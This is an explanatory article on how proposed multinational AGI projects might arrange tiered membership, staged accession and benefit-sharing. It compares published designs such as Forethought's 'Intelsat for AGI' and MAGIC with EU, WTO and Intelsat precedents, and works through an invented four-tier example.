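# Tiered Membership and Staged Accession in Joint AGI Projects

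## What a tiered joint AGI project is

A joint AGI project is a programme in which several governments sponsor and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people can do. No group of governments had announced one by December 2026, although researchers have drafted proposals for several. A founding government would have to decide early on whom to invite. Starting with a handful of close allies would make it easier to agree quickly and keep the project's secrets, while inviting every state would give the project more legitimacy and leave fewer countries with a reason to build rival systems. Tiered membership is meant to secure some of the advantages of both approaches. A few states build the systems, others join on lesser terms, and some of those may be able to move to a higher tier later.

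### A few allies or every state

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, compares a project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States with one led by the United Nations. The coalition would be easier to form and would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, and a deadlocked Security Council could not stall it. But it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, and if China were left out, it might race against the project or come into conflict with it. The note also treats extra participants as a security disadvantage when comparing a joint project with a purely American one. That disadvantage would presumably be greater in a project of 190 states.

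Both sides of this trade-off are a little oversimplified. A small group agrees quickly only if its members want roughly the same thing, and US allies might well want more control than Washington would give them. Universal membership does not stop anyone from building a rival system. A member that gets very little from the project has almost as much reason to build its own as a state that never joined, so what a state receives probably matters more here than whether it is a member.

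Forethought's requirements include that countries outside the project should actively benefit from it, especially those that could steal the technology or catch up by cutting corners on safety, because they then have less to gain from theft, espionage or racing. Tiering relies on this idea. If states can benefit without having a say in the project, a small core of members can move quickly and protect its secrets while still giving outsiders a reason not to steal the technology or race.

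The same idea can serve as an excuse. Forethought concedes that its own short list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and defends it only because it may be the one feasible way to get any international control over AGI. A government told it may become an "associate" has to work out whether it is getting something of value or just a title, which depends on what the project hands over.

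### What there is to share

Developers produce a leading AI model in a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the numbers that make up the model. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time. A run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). "Compute" refers both to this computation and to the chips that supply it.

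Membership rules can limit the computation used to train a model. Forethought's draft treaty forbids members to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approves, and lets the project move the limit as methods improve. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would take about 290 days to reach the limit. Such a rule therefore affects almost no one except the owners of a few very large data centres.

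Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, and the original owner cannot take the copy back. The owner can instead keep the weights private and sell remote access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The owner then sets the price and can refuse some requests or cut off a customer's access.

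A government can cut off foreign access to a model hosted by a company in its country. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The US government later lifted the restriction, but foreign users had learned that their access lasted only as long as it allowed. The order would not have affected a state that held a copy of the weights.

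A country with plenty of advanced chips can run models at home and perhaps train its own, so a project that sells chips to outsiders gives them independence and some of the means to compete. Sharing income with a state avoids this risk because the project can pay the state without giving it access to any technology.

A project can grant each of these separately. The draft treaty for a body Forethought calls "Intelsat for AGI" lets members buy frontier chips, while non-members that follow its restrictions get paid API access and a share of the profits but no right to buy the chips. The broadest division is between development membership, which is the right to help build the systems and make decisions about them, and access to outputs, which is the right to use the finished systems or share in what they earn.

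A charter that promises access to "finished" systems would have to specify which systems it means and how soon after completion members get access. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* that the most capable models are often unreleased. If the charter promised access only to what the project releases, the core could keep that promise while working with a much stronger system.

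The term "AGI" needs even more careful definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model might represent AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Forethought's definition is stricter than the word often implies, requiring AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. A US executive order of 29 September 2026 uses the term "Super Intelligence" and, as Bello notes, defines it as whatever "artificial intelligence" already covered. If a charter promised outer tiers new rights once AGI arrived, the core would owe them those rights today under a loose definition, but might not for years under Forethought's. Forethought's draft has an expert committee settle the date if necessary, because the treaty's interim arrangements must give way to permanent ones within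 five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

### An invented project with four tiers

Suppose five allied governments sign a treaty to develop AGI together, and call their project the Compact. They want to keep the core group small without having a hundred other governments work against them, so they create four tiers. A tier is a class of participants with the same rights and duties.

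| Tier | States | What a state may do | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Build the systems, hold the weights, vote on everything | Most of the money; no frontier training runs outside the Compact |
| Associates | 12 | Buy advanced chips, send engineers to test models for safety, vote on prices and terms of access | A yearly contribution; inspection of the data centres that house the chips |
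| Observers | 20 | Attend the council, speak there, read safety reports | A register of all large data centres on their soil |
| Non-members in good standing | 60 | Use finished systems through an API at a fixed price, receive a share of income | No frontier training runs; checks that this is so |

The core tier builds the systems and makes the main decisions. An observer may attend meetings and receive some information but cannot vote. An associate has some of a member's rights and duties, and in some organisations associate status is a step towards full membership. The sixty states at the bottom are legally outside the Compact, but they count as a tier because they have fixed rights and duties. The remaining states have not signed any agreement and receive nothing from the project.

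The Compact has four concentric tiers. Each inner tier has all the rights of the next one out, and more. The ban on frontier training runs outside the project applies to all four.

A country with strong universities, two large data centres and no company at the frontier would have different rights at each tier. As a non-member in good standing, it can let its hospitals and firms use the Compact's models, and its treasury collects a small payment each year. As an observer, it also sees the safety test results, and its minister can complain about them to the council. As an associate, it can fill its data centres with new chips and send engineers to help with the testing. It still cannot see the weights, and only core members vote on whether the core should train a more powerful model next year, which may be the decision the country's citizens care about most.

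The table sorts states into tiers, and two further provisions determine whether a state can move between them. Staged accession is entry in steps, each of which opens when the state meets set conditions. For example, the Compact might require two years of clean inspections before a non-member becomes an observer, and a working export-control law before an observer becomes an associate. An open-door rule is a standing promise that any state meeting the stated conditions may join. A project with stages but no open-door rule can still reject a candidate that has met every condition. If a project has an open-door rule but no stages, candidates must qualify for core membership in a single step, which few would manage.

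A state in the bottom tier of the table gives up its own frontier training runs on the day it signs, but receives the benefits over many years, through an API that the core can switch off. No wording fully removes this imbalance. It hardly matters for a country that could never have afforded a frontier run, because that country has given up nothing. It matters a great deal for the few countries that could afford one, and those are the ones the core most needs to keep from racing.

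### Where things stood in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the nearest thing to a joint AGI project was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), launched three days earlier. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, are pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, an expected start in the second quarter of 2027, and the aim of relying less on American and Chinese providers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years.

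EFAI has several governments behind it and will work on frontier models, so it meets part of the definition. But its announced purpose is research, including research into new kinds of model, which is a narrower aim than AGI. It also looks small. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts its computing at 100 million chip-hours a year, though this is a machine-written news summary and so a weak source. If the figure is right, and the chips matched the H100 at the same 40 per cent of peak speed, a year of EFAI's computing would come to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a seventh of the amount above which Forethought's treaty would require permission. Newer chips would narrow the gap.

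Other groups of states have formed around AI, but none of them builds it. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed a "Kyoto Vision" on using AI to speed up scientific discovery, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Two other groups are Pax Silica, which is led by the US and focuses on AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which 29 countries signed up to found in July 2026.

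Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that together such countries can keep some real choice over the technology. Winter-Levy reports that some people already want these countries to pool resources and build frontier models and hardware together, though this interest falls short of a treaty.

The tiered designs are therefore tentative proposals that nobody has tried. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of its contents as closer to work in progress, from a line of research that the organisation does not currently plan to pursue. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an earlier plan that is also untried, would permit only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI and would share the benefits among the states that sign.

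The limited evidence comes from organisations that have used membership tiers, candidate stages and entry tests, most of them for decades: the European Union, NATO, the World Trade Organization (WTO), the CPTPP (a Pacific trade pact), the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, and intelligence-sharing alliances between governments. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a trade concession, model weights cannot be withdrawn once a project's core members have shared them. But these organisations do show how states behave when others control their admission, and AGI is unlikely to change that behaviour entirely.

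### The decisions a designer must take

The founders of a project like the Compact would have to settle eight questions. They are listed roughly in the order in which each answer starts to limit the next.

1. What form should the differences between states take? Circles around a core are one option. States could also move towards the same obligations at different speeds, or join for some subjects and stay out of others.
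2. Who gets which rights? Building, voting, using the systems and sharing the income can all go to different states.
3. Which secrets may each tier see? An associate that tests models for safety has to learn something about them, and some of what it learns might help it build its own.
4. What must a state do to enter, and can anyone check that it has done it?
5. How many stages lie between signing up and full membership, and what does a state gain at each? If all the rewards come at the end, a candidate may give up halfway.
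6. Who decides on admission? If every core state has a veto, one of them can keep a rival out for good, whatever the conditions say.
7. What do the founders promise to states that are still outside, and why should those states believe it?
8. How do the tiers themselves change? The five states that built the first system may find, ten years on, that they like being five.

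## Choosing between different speeds, circles and subjects

European governments have argued since the 1970s about what form the differences between members should take. Cooperation in which members of one organisation take on different obligations is called differentiated integration. Alexander Stubb's *A Categorization of Differentiated Integration* (1996) sorts it into three forms. His doctoral thesis, *Flexible integration and the Amsterdam Treaty*, restates the three forms and reports at least 37 English terms for them, along with 17 in French and 6 in German.

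### Three ways for members to differ

In a multi-speed arrangement, all members accept the same goal but reach it at different times. States that are willing and able go first, on the assumption that the others will follow. New EU members usually get such transition periods. Finland, for example, had extra time to adapt its farming and environmental rules.

Under variable geometry, some states go further together, and the gap between them and the rest may be permanent. In 1985, for example, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Schengen agreement on ending border checks, outside the Community's treaties and without the other members.

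In an à la carte arrangement, members choose which subjects to take part in and share only a minimum of common aims. Denmark has stayed out of the single currency, and Ireland out of Schengen. Sweden won an exemption for snus, a form of tobacco that is illegal elsewhere in the EU. Stubb explains that about a tenth of Swedish voters used it and that the government needed their votes to win the referendum on joining.

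Variable geometry differs only slightly from à la carte. Stubb's distinction is that members opt in to something new under variable geometry and opt out of something the others have adopted under à la carte. Schengen has been an example of both, because the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 brought it into the EU and Ireland then needed an opt-out.

Stubb classes concentric circles as a form of variable geometry, but they are a strict form. Variable geometry generally allows groups to overlap, so a state can be central to a joint aircraft programme and absent from a joint army corps. With concentric circles, the same few states are at the centre of everything, as in the invented Compact.

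Real arrangements often mix the forms. When eleven countries started the euro in 1999, Greece wanted to join but had not met the economic conditions. It joined two years later, as is meant to happen in a multi-speed design. Britain and Denmark had negotiated opt-outs. Sweden, which still uses the krona, had no opt-out but did not qualify because it had not joined the exchange-rate mechanism or made its central bank sufficiently independent.

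Some WTO agreements bind only the members that sign them, and these agreements differ in who gets the benefits. Members that sign the Agreement on Government Procurement open their public contracts to one another's companies, and outsiders gain no right to bid. Members that joined the Information Technology Agreement promised to abolish tariffs on computers and similar goods from every WTO member. A WTO member could therefore stay out, keep its own tariffs and still sell these goods to the participants duty-free.

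Negotiators can also agree on a word but use it to mean different arrangements. In the talks that led to the Amsterdam Treaty, according to Stubb, the French understood "flexibility" as a way to create a closed hard core, the Germans as a way to pull hesitant states along, and the British as a way to opt out. The treaty contained no multi-speed provisions, some variable geometry and a lot of à la carte. Founders of an AGI project could easily do the same if their charter offered "flexible participation" without stating whether they expect the outer states to move inwards.

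### Whether to start small

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued that organisations which begin with a few committed states tend to end up "deeper" than those which begin with many, meaning that members have to change their behaviour more. Gilligan (2004) sets out the reasoning in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* States differ in how much cooperation they want, but the agreement holds them all to one level, which they choose by voting, so the result is close to what a middling member wants. If eleven states join and a simple majority decides, the sixth keenest gets its way, whereas the third keenest does if only the keenest five join. On this reasoning, the founders should keep reluctant states out until those states want more cooperation.

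The order of entry can matter even if no state's preferences change. Suppose nine states are deciding how many surprise inspections a year each must allow at its data centres. Their preferred numbers are 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. They start from zero and can raise or lower the number by one at a time with a two-thirds majority, the rule that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume. If all nine join at once, at least six support each increase up to four. Only five want a fifth inspection, so the number stays at four.

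Now suppose the three keenest states start alone and admit the others one by one, in order of keenness.

| Members | Votes needed for a change | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 |

The same nine states end up with six inspections instead of four because latecomers need a two-thirds majority to overturn the founders' decision. The number would have stayed at eight if the founders had also delayed the last applicant's admission until it was content with eight inspections.

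This advantage depends on the voting rule. With a simple majority, the nine states would end up at five in either order. Starting small also has a drawback, because six of the nine states allow no inspections until they join. That may be tolerable in a trade agreement, but in an AGI project the years before they join could be when a rival is most likely to catch up.

There is some evidence that cooperation weakens as membership grows. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of the WTO and its predecessor, the GATT, found that both had their largest effect on trade when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect shrank and eventually became statistically insignificant. But later members may have differed from the founders in other ways, so the study does not show that size alone was responsible.

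### When members may have different obligations

Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to do the same thing. Suppose two countries on a polluted sea have agreed on strict limits, and a third will accept only a lax one. Letting the third country in gives the other two no reason to pollute more, and all three are better off if its lax limit is below what it emits now.

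Gilligan works this out for five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, making 6 in total. A treaty among the first four brings the total down to about 3.5. A treaty among all five brings it down to about 2.2, even though the fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third. Three of the original four also cut more than before, from 0.33 units each to 0.11, because they now get something from the fifth state in return. (The remaining state, which proposes the treaty, uses its position to pollute slightly more.)

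The weak point is the fifth state's motive for joining. By Gilligan's figures, it would be better off outside, benefiting from the others' cuts while making none. It joins only because the model assumes that a single refusal blocks the treaty, so holding out merely prolongs the talks. The founders of an AGI project would probably go ahead without a state that refused, so they would need another way to make joining worthwhile. They can reserve API access, chips and income for states that keep the rules, but any safety that comes from having fewer rival training runs also benefits states that accept no limits.

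Gilligan accepts that some subjects require one policy for all. A currency union has a single money supply, and European governments argued about whether to leave the less disciplined countries out of theirs. So the founders of an AGI project would need to know which of its duties resemble emission limits and which resemble a currency.

### Whether latecomers catch up

The EU's record suggests that the choice depends on why a state is behind. Schimmelfennig and Winzen's *Instrumental and Constitutional Differentiation in the European Union* (2014) separates differences that arise when new members join, mostly over money and efficiency, from differences that arise when governments revise the treaties. Their *Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties* finds that existing members impose the first kind on newcomers because they fear economic losses and doubt the newcomers' administrative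 capacity. In treaty revisions, states with strong national identities win opt-outs by threatening to block the whole text. Their book *Ever Looser Union?* adds that the states with such opt-outs tend to be wealthier and that the opt-outs concern core state powers.

Newcomers seem to catch up. Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023), in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union*, observe that differences within the EU have been consolidating, partly because the exemptions from its eastern enlargement have expired. Their other reasons are less encouraging for a designer of tiered membership. Britain's opt-outs ended when it left, and no new treaties or accessions created more exemptions.

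Opt-outs last longer, although they are not always permanent. Genschel, Jachtenfuchs and Migliorati (2022) argue in *Differentiated integration as symbolic politics?* that states that opt out of a policy often have strong reasons to rejoin it, and that participating states have good reasons to help them. Denmark gave up its defence opt-out in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it has kept its own currency. Opt-outs also do not guarantee that a state will stay. Malang and Schraff point out in *How Differentiated Integration Shapes the Constraining Dissensus* that Britain had important opt-outs but still left the EU.

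A deadline and some technical help may be enough for a country that wants to join an AGI project but has no working export-control office, which is roughly the position of a new EU member. A timetable is unlikely to move a country that stays back because it wants a national AI programme or distrusts the core, as Denmark does with the euro. Sweden shows that a state can fail a condition on purpose. Similarly, a government that promised to admit inspectors "once the necessary law is in place" might never pass the law.

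### Two tracks for the AI summits

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to concentric circles for a much looser undertaking, the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. A core group would meet in Track 1 to address the governance of the most capable systems. Its members would set that track's agenda and choose the summit's hosts from among themselves. Leading AI companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would bring in a wider set of countries to discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

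Entry to Track 1 would depend on criteria that the organisers review periodically. The suggested criteria are a country's AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of expert talent and regulation of AI. Velasco and colleagues use these to list sixteen possible members, including the United States, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union.

Reviewing the criteria makes it possible for Track 2 countries to move up, but it does not make the design multi-speed. Nobody promises that they will move up, and most of the criteria measure assets that a poor country cannot acquire through good conduct. A review could also make the criteria stricter. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all took part at Bletchley but are not on the list of sixteen, so the reform would demote them.

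The proposal defends the narrow core by arguing that a small group can agree more easily and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions with a broader remit. The second argument is doubtful because, according to Natorski (2025) in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. Still, the summits mainly produce declarations and voluntary commitments, so being left out of Track 1 harms a country far less than being left out of an AGI project would.

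### Which duties can differ in an AGI project

The Compact could use all three of Stubb's forms at once. It could give new associates three years to set up an inspectorate, reserve building the systems for its five core states indefinitely, and let any member choose which research programmes to join. Whether an exemption is safe depends mostly on how it affects everyone else; Sweden's exemption from the EU ban on selling snus, for example, does not harm Belgians.

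Differences in funding pass this test easily. If a poorer member pays less, the others pay more or the project buys fewer chips, but nobody faces a new danger. Under existing EU rules, the states taking part in a variable-geometry scheme normally pay its costs, apart from administration. Hosting can differ too, and probably should, because large data centres need a lot of electricity and every additional site that holds model weights is another place from which someone could steal them. Research can be à la carte, with one group of states testing models for safety and another adapting them for medicine.

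Limits on outside training runs differ from the cuts in Gilligan's model, where a small cut by a reluctant state still helps because the harm adds up across states. A single frontier training run in one country may produce the rival system that all the others gave up building. If every member accepted Forethought's proposed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP except one, which held out for 10²⁸, that state could use ten times as much computation on a model as any other member could without the project's approval. AI companies would have a reason to move there, and the other governments would soon ask for the same exemption. A delay would be nearly as bad as an opt-out, because a two-year transition period would leave time for several training runs.

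Bongardt and Torres, in *From Variable Geometry EU to Variable Geometry Europe?*, argue that variable geometry works only around a "common solid core", meaning shared commitments rather than a group of leading states. In an AGI project, the limit on training runs outside the project would have to be one of those commitments. Such a limit can apply equally to all members, including the strongest, as Forethought's would. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, by contrast, exempts five states.

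Countries under the same limit can be inspected differently. A country with no large data centres might only have to keep a register, while one with several would need inspectors on site. The limits themselves could also differ somewhat, provided they all stay well below what a frontier model requires. If a powerful state refused the common limit, a higher one with proper inspections could be better than none. But a limit high enough for a frontier run would permit that state to race the project.

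## How published proposals arrange their tiers

Six published designs give enough detail to compare, and two of them are recent. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" (2026) is the fullest plan for a joint AGI project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the most dangerous AI development. They would have to bring in other countries, just as the leaders of a joint project would.

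The other four designs date from 2023 and 2024, before GPT-5, and are best read as history. One is MAGIC, the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues for a single worldwide developer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would build or buy advanced AI and distribute it. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that allied governments regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits with other members and keep advanced chips from states that refused to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together.

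| Design | Founders | Who may join later | What outsiders receive | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, 2026 | US and eight allies | Governments and very large companies that buy shares and accept the rules | API access, a share of profits, trade and a promise about sovereignty, if they keep the limits | All AI-related trade |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | US and China | Every state, though the two founders choose who joins them on the council | Benefits come with joining | Chips, then sanctions, then possible sabotage or military strikes |
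| Belfield, 2024 | US and democratic allies | Allies, perhaps only if they sign a separate agreement on chips | Reassurance through inspections, for adversaries | Advanced chips |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | US and democratic allies | Most states that accept the whole package | Benefits come with joining | Frontier chips and software |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Possibly US and China, with others | Every state | Benefits come with joining | Chips and the equipment to make them |
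| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Governments and companies | States that accept rules on AI | Benefits may come with joining | Access to the Collaborative's systems |

### Who founds the project

Forethought proposes nine founding countries. It picks the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand because they belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance whose members are used to sharing secrets. It picks the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips, which gives them some power over anyone who wants to build AI.

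By that reasoning Taiwan should come ahead of most of them, since the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips when O'Keefe wrote. Forethought leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join, and leaves China out because it presumes Washington would not accept it as a founder. Belfield thought China was unlikely to join anyway and put Taiwan on the list. Their choice of founders therefore depends partly on which states they hope to attract later.

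China would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a fellow party to a treaty it was leading, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the AI treaty, Taiwan would similarly take on the duties of a member without formally being one.

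Forethought would like a few democracies to form a coalition before they approach the United States, because they could ask for more together. They could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China. Belfield had doubted a similar threat, that the allies might build their own project, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection and all the allies would much prefer a project that included the United States.

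Forethought accepts that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it. It also says the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would still control most of what happens. This makes the project easier to start, but it also suggests that the other eight founders would gain rather little from joining.

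Forethought describes its proposal as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and supports an international project only tentatively. Its main worries are that such a project would be very unusual, might make bad or slow decisions, and could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. Forethought thinks governments are most likely to create the project if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a rapidly increasing pace, but it thinks those leaders probably will not expect one.

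The halt needs the United States and its rival China to take part from the start, and everyone else to follow fairly soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Ben Harack, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, is the main middle-power plan, and it includes neither the United States nor China as a founder. Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* suggests that the plan could matter to countries like the United Kingdom, which have significant AI capabilities but are far behind the two leaders. These "bridge powers" would share the cost of pre-training,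 the first large stage of training a model. They would focus research on promising areas where they did not need to match American or Chinese scale, and sell reliable AI to industries that cannot risk errors.

Leicht complains in *The Moonshot* that nobody with ambitions of this kind is working out how to protect a project from both American coercion and a backlash at home. A founding group without the United States would have an unusual problem with its outer tiers. The United States would be the most important outsider, but the group could hardly threaten it with a loss of access, because American companies design most of the chips the group would use.

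### Who may join later

Under Forethought's proposal, any government could join by buying shares in the project and accepting its rules, including the limit on training runs outside it. The draft treaty expressly invites China, the European Union and Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei"). Companies worth more than $1 trillion could also buy shares, which would earn them profits but no votes. Forethought hopes that this will make the plan more acceptable to the private sector and raise more capital. The founders would hold 67 per cent of the shares and countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to latecomers in stages to pay for successive training runs.

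Rejecting a willing applicant counts as a major decision and requires a special majority of the members. A state that pays and accepts the rules therefore gets in unless that majority opposes it, which is close to an open-door rule.

The price could still keep most countries out. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. If the project had to raise that sum from its shareholders, a seat on the board of governors, which requires a stake of more than 1 per cent, would cost more than $10 billion. Even if companies bought none of the shares on sale, there would be enough for only 22 new board members.

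To join, China would have to give up its own frontier training and buy a minority stake in a project where the United States holds most of the votes. Forethought argues that countries would join because they would otherwise have no control over an American AGI. That argument is much stronger for Canada than for China, which has several frontier developers of its own.

MAGIC would be open to every state, but most would have a limited role. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted its founders to make early and credible commitments that all nations could take part, but recognised that wide participation could make the facility less secure. They therefore proposed that many states join the ban on outside development while few people take part in the most advanced research. MAGIC would vet individual scientists for expertise, conflicts of interest and security, and try to represent different countries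 among them. Most member states would give up frontier AI in return for benefits, roughly like Forethought's non-members in good standing, so counting members would greatly overstate how inclusive MAGIC is.

O'Keefe would admit most states that agree to regulate frontier AI at home, take part in sharing its benefits and help keep dangerous systems from non-members. O'Keefe leaves open whether members must be democracies, but warns that the scheme would be much weaker without China if China built an independent chip industry. If so, authoritarian states would have the best chance of an invitation if they could manage without joining.

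The phases in Belfield's plan describe how the project grows and include no path to membership for any state. The partners first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips, then use those chips to train a frontier model. If that works, they build a larger cluster every year or two. In the fourth phase, they absorb the remaining private and national projects, mainly by getting chipmakers to sell the partners the best chips first. The fifth phase is agreements with adversaries.

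Even then, adversaries would not become members, because Belfield considers the risk of espionage and theft too high. They would get inspections and other evidence that the project was not threatening them, perhaps including edited results of its safety tests. Belfield argues that a joint project can offer better reassurance than a national one, because it has to tell its own partners when a training run will start and how large it will be, and can share some of this with adversaries. The weakness is that rivals would get no formal reassurance before the fifth phase, when the project could be buying most of the world's best chips.

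Scher and colleagues would let any state join as an ordinary party but give real power only to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a third member. It may invite selected parties to its discussions and give them sensitive information. Those parties would be observers for as long as the council allowed. Other parties could recommend changes to the treaty, but the council would not have to adopt them.

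Ho and colleagues speculate that the Frontier AI Collaborative could use membership as a reward, offering entry and access to its technology to countries that agree to regulate AI more strictly or restrict military uses. They also warn that a club of like-minded countries governing AI can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later. Intelsat, the organisation Forethought takes as its model, did enlist other countries after it was founded.

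### How the original Intelsat opened up

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States wanted a small founding group because it would agree faster, and expected to persuade developing countries later. To get favourable terms quickly, the United States had to accept that everyone would negotiate permanent terms later. More countries could join in the meantime, but together they could hold at most 17 per cent of the votes, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

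The interim agreements also set some of the terms for the permanent ones. Membership had to be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and every party had to have some say in policy. Negotiations began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had been running it.

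The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) gave every member state one vote in an assembly, while a separate body, with votes weighted by use, handled daily management. All users paid the same rate for the same kind of service, including some who had not invested in the system. Access to outputs was thus separate from membership, as it would be in Forethought's plan.

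Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a dominant founder can later give up some control. But the United States made its largest concessions after it had got most of what it wanted, since Intelsat's satellites already reached every continent by 1969. Intersputnik, the rival system the Soviet Union launched in 1971, stayed small. Opening up was also fairly safe, because a country doesn't learn how to build a satellite by making telephone calls through one. A customer with access to a powerful AI model, however, could use it to help develop another. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites. It also argues that the United States needs its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, which should give them more bargaining power.

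"Intelsat for AGI" copies the interim stage but not the promises about what would follow. Its draft requires permanent arrangements by a fixed date, but does not specify who will then have the right to join or whether the American share must shrink. A government deciding whether to accept a lower tier for ten or fifteen years would probably want both points settled in writing.

### What cooperation earns

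Under Forethought's draft, a state outside the project remains in good standing if it has verifiably stayed below the limit on training runs, or had permission to exceed that limit, and has not carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. Such a state receives API access, the right to trade in products that AI develops, a promise of a fair share of newly valuable resources, and part of the 10 per cent of shares set aside for countries in good standing. Half of that 10 per cent goes to countries in equal amounts and half according to population.

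If the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year and all 190 or so countries qualified, Kenya, with about 0.7 per cent of the world's people, would receive around $600 million, or $11 a person. India would receive about $9 billion, or $6 a person. The United States would earn at least $520 billion, or about $1,500 a person, although it would also have paid for its shares. India would get less per person than Kenya, even though it might have a serious national programme to give up.

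In Forethought's proposal, states in good standing also receive a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries outside that group do not, and they could easily read the promise's absence as a threat. A project that wants to discourage other states from racing would do better to make the promise to everyone.

In O'Keefe's proposal, benefits go to members and might include subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training or cash. O'Keefe wanted recipient countries to lead in defining these benefits and to help shape the whole scheme from the start. None of the other designs gives poorer countries so much influence over the offer. O'Keefe also notes that a state given a generous offer might accept chips or model weights and then leave with them.

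MAGIC describes the facility's likely first benefits as scientific discoveries, such as new medical treatments. Once the facility had checked them for safety, it could share them with every member at almost no extra cost. This would avoid O'Keefe's problem, since a country that left with a cancer treatment would not have gained the means to build AGI.

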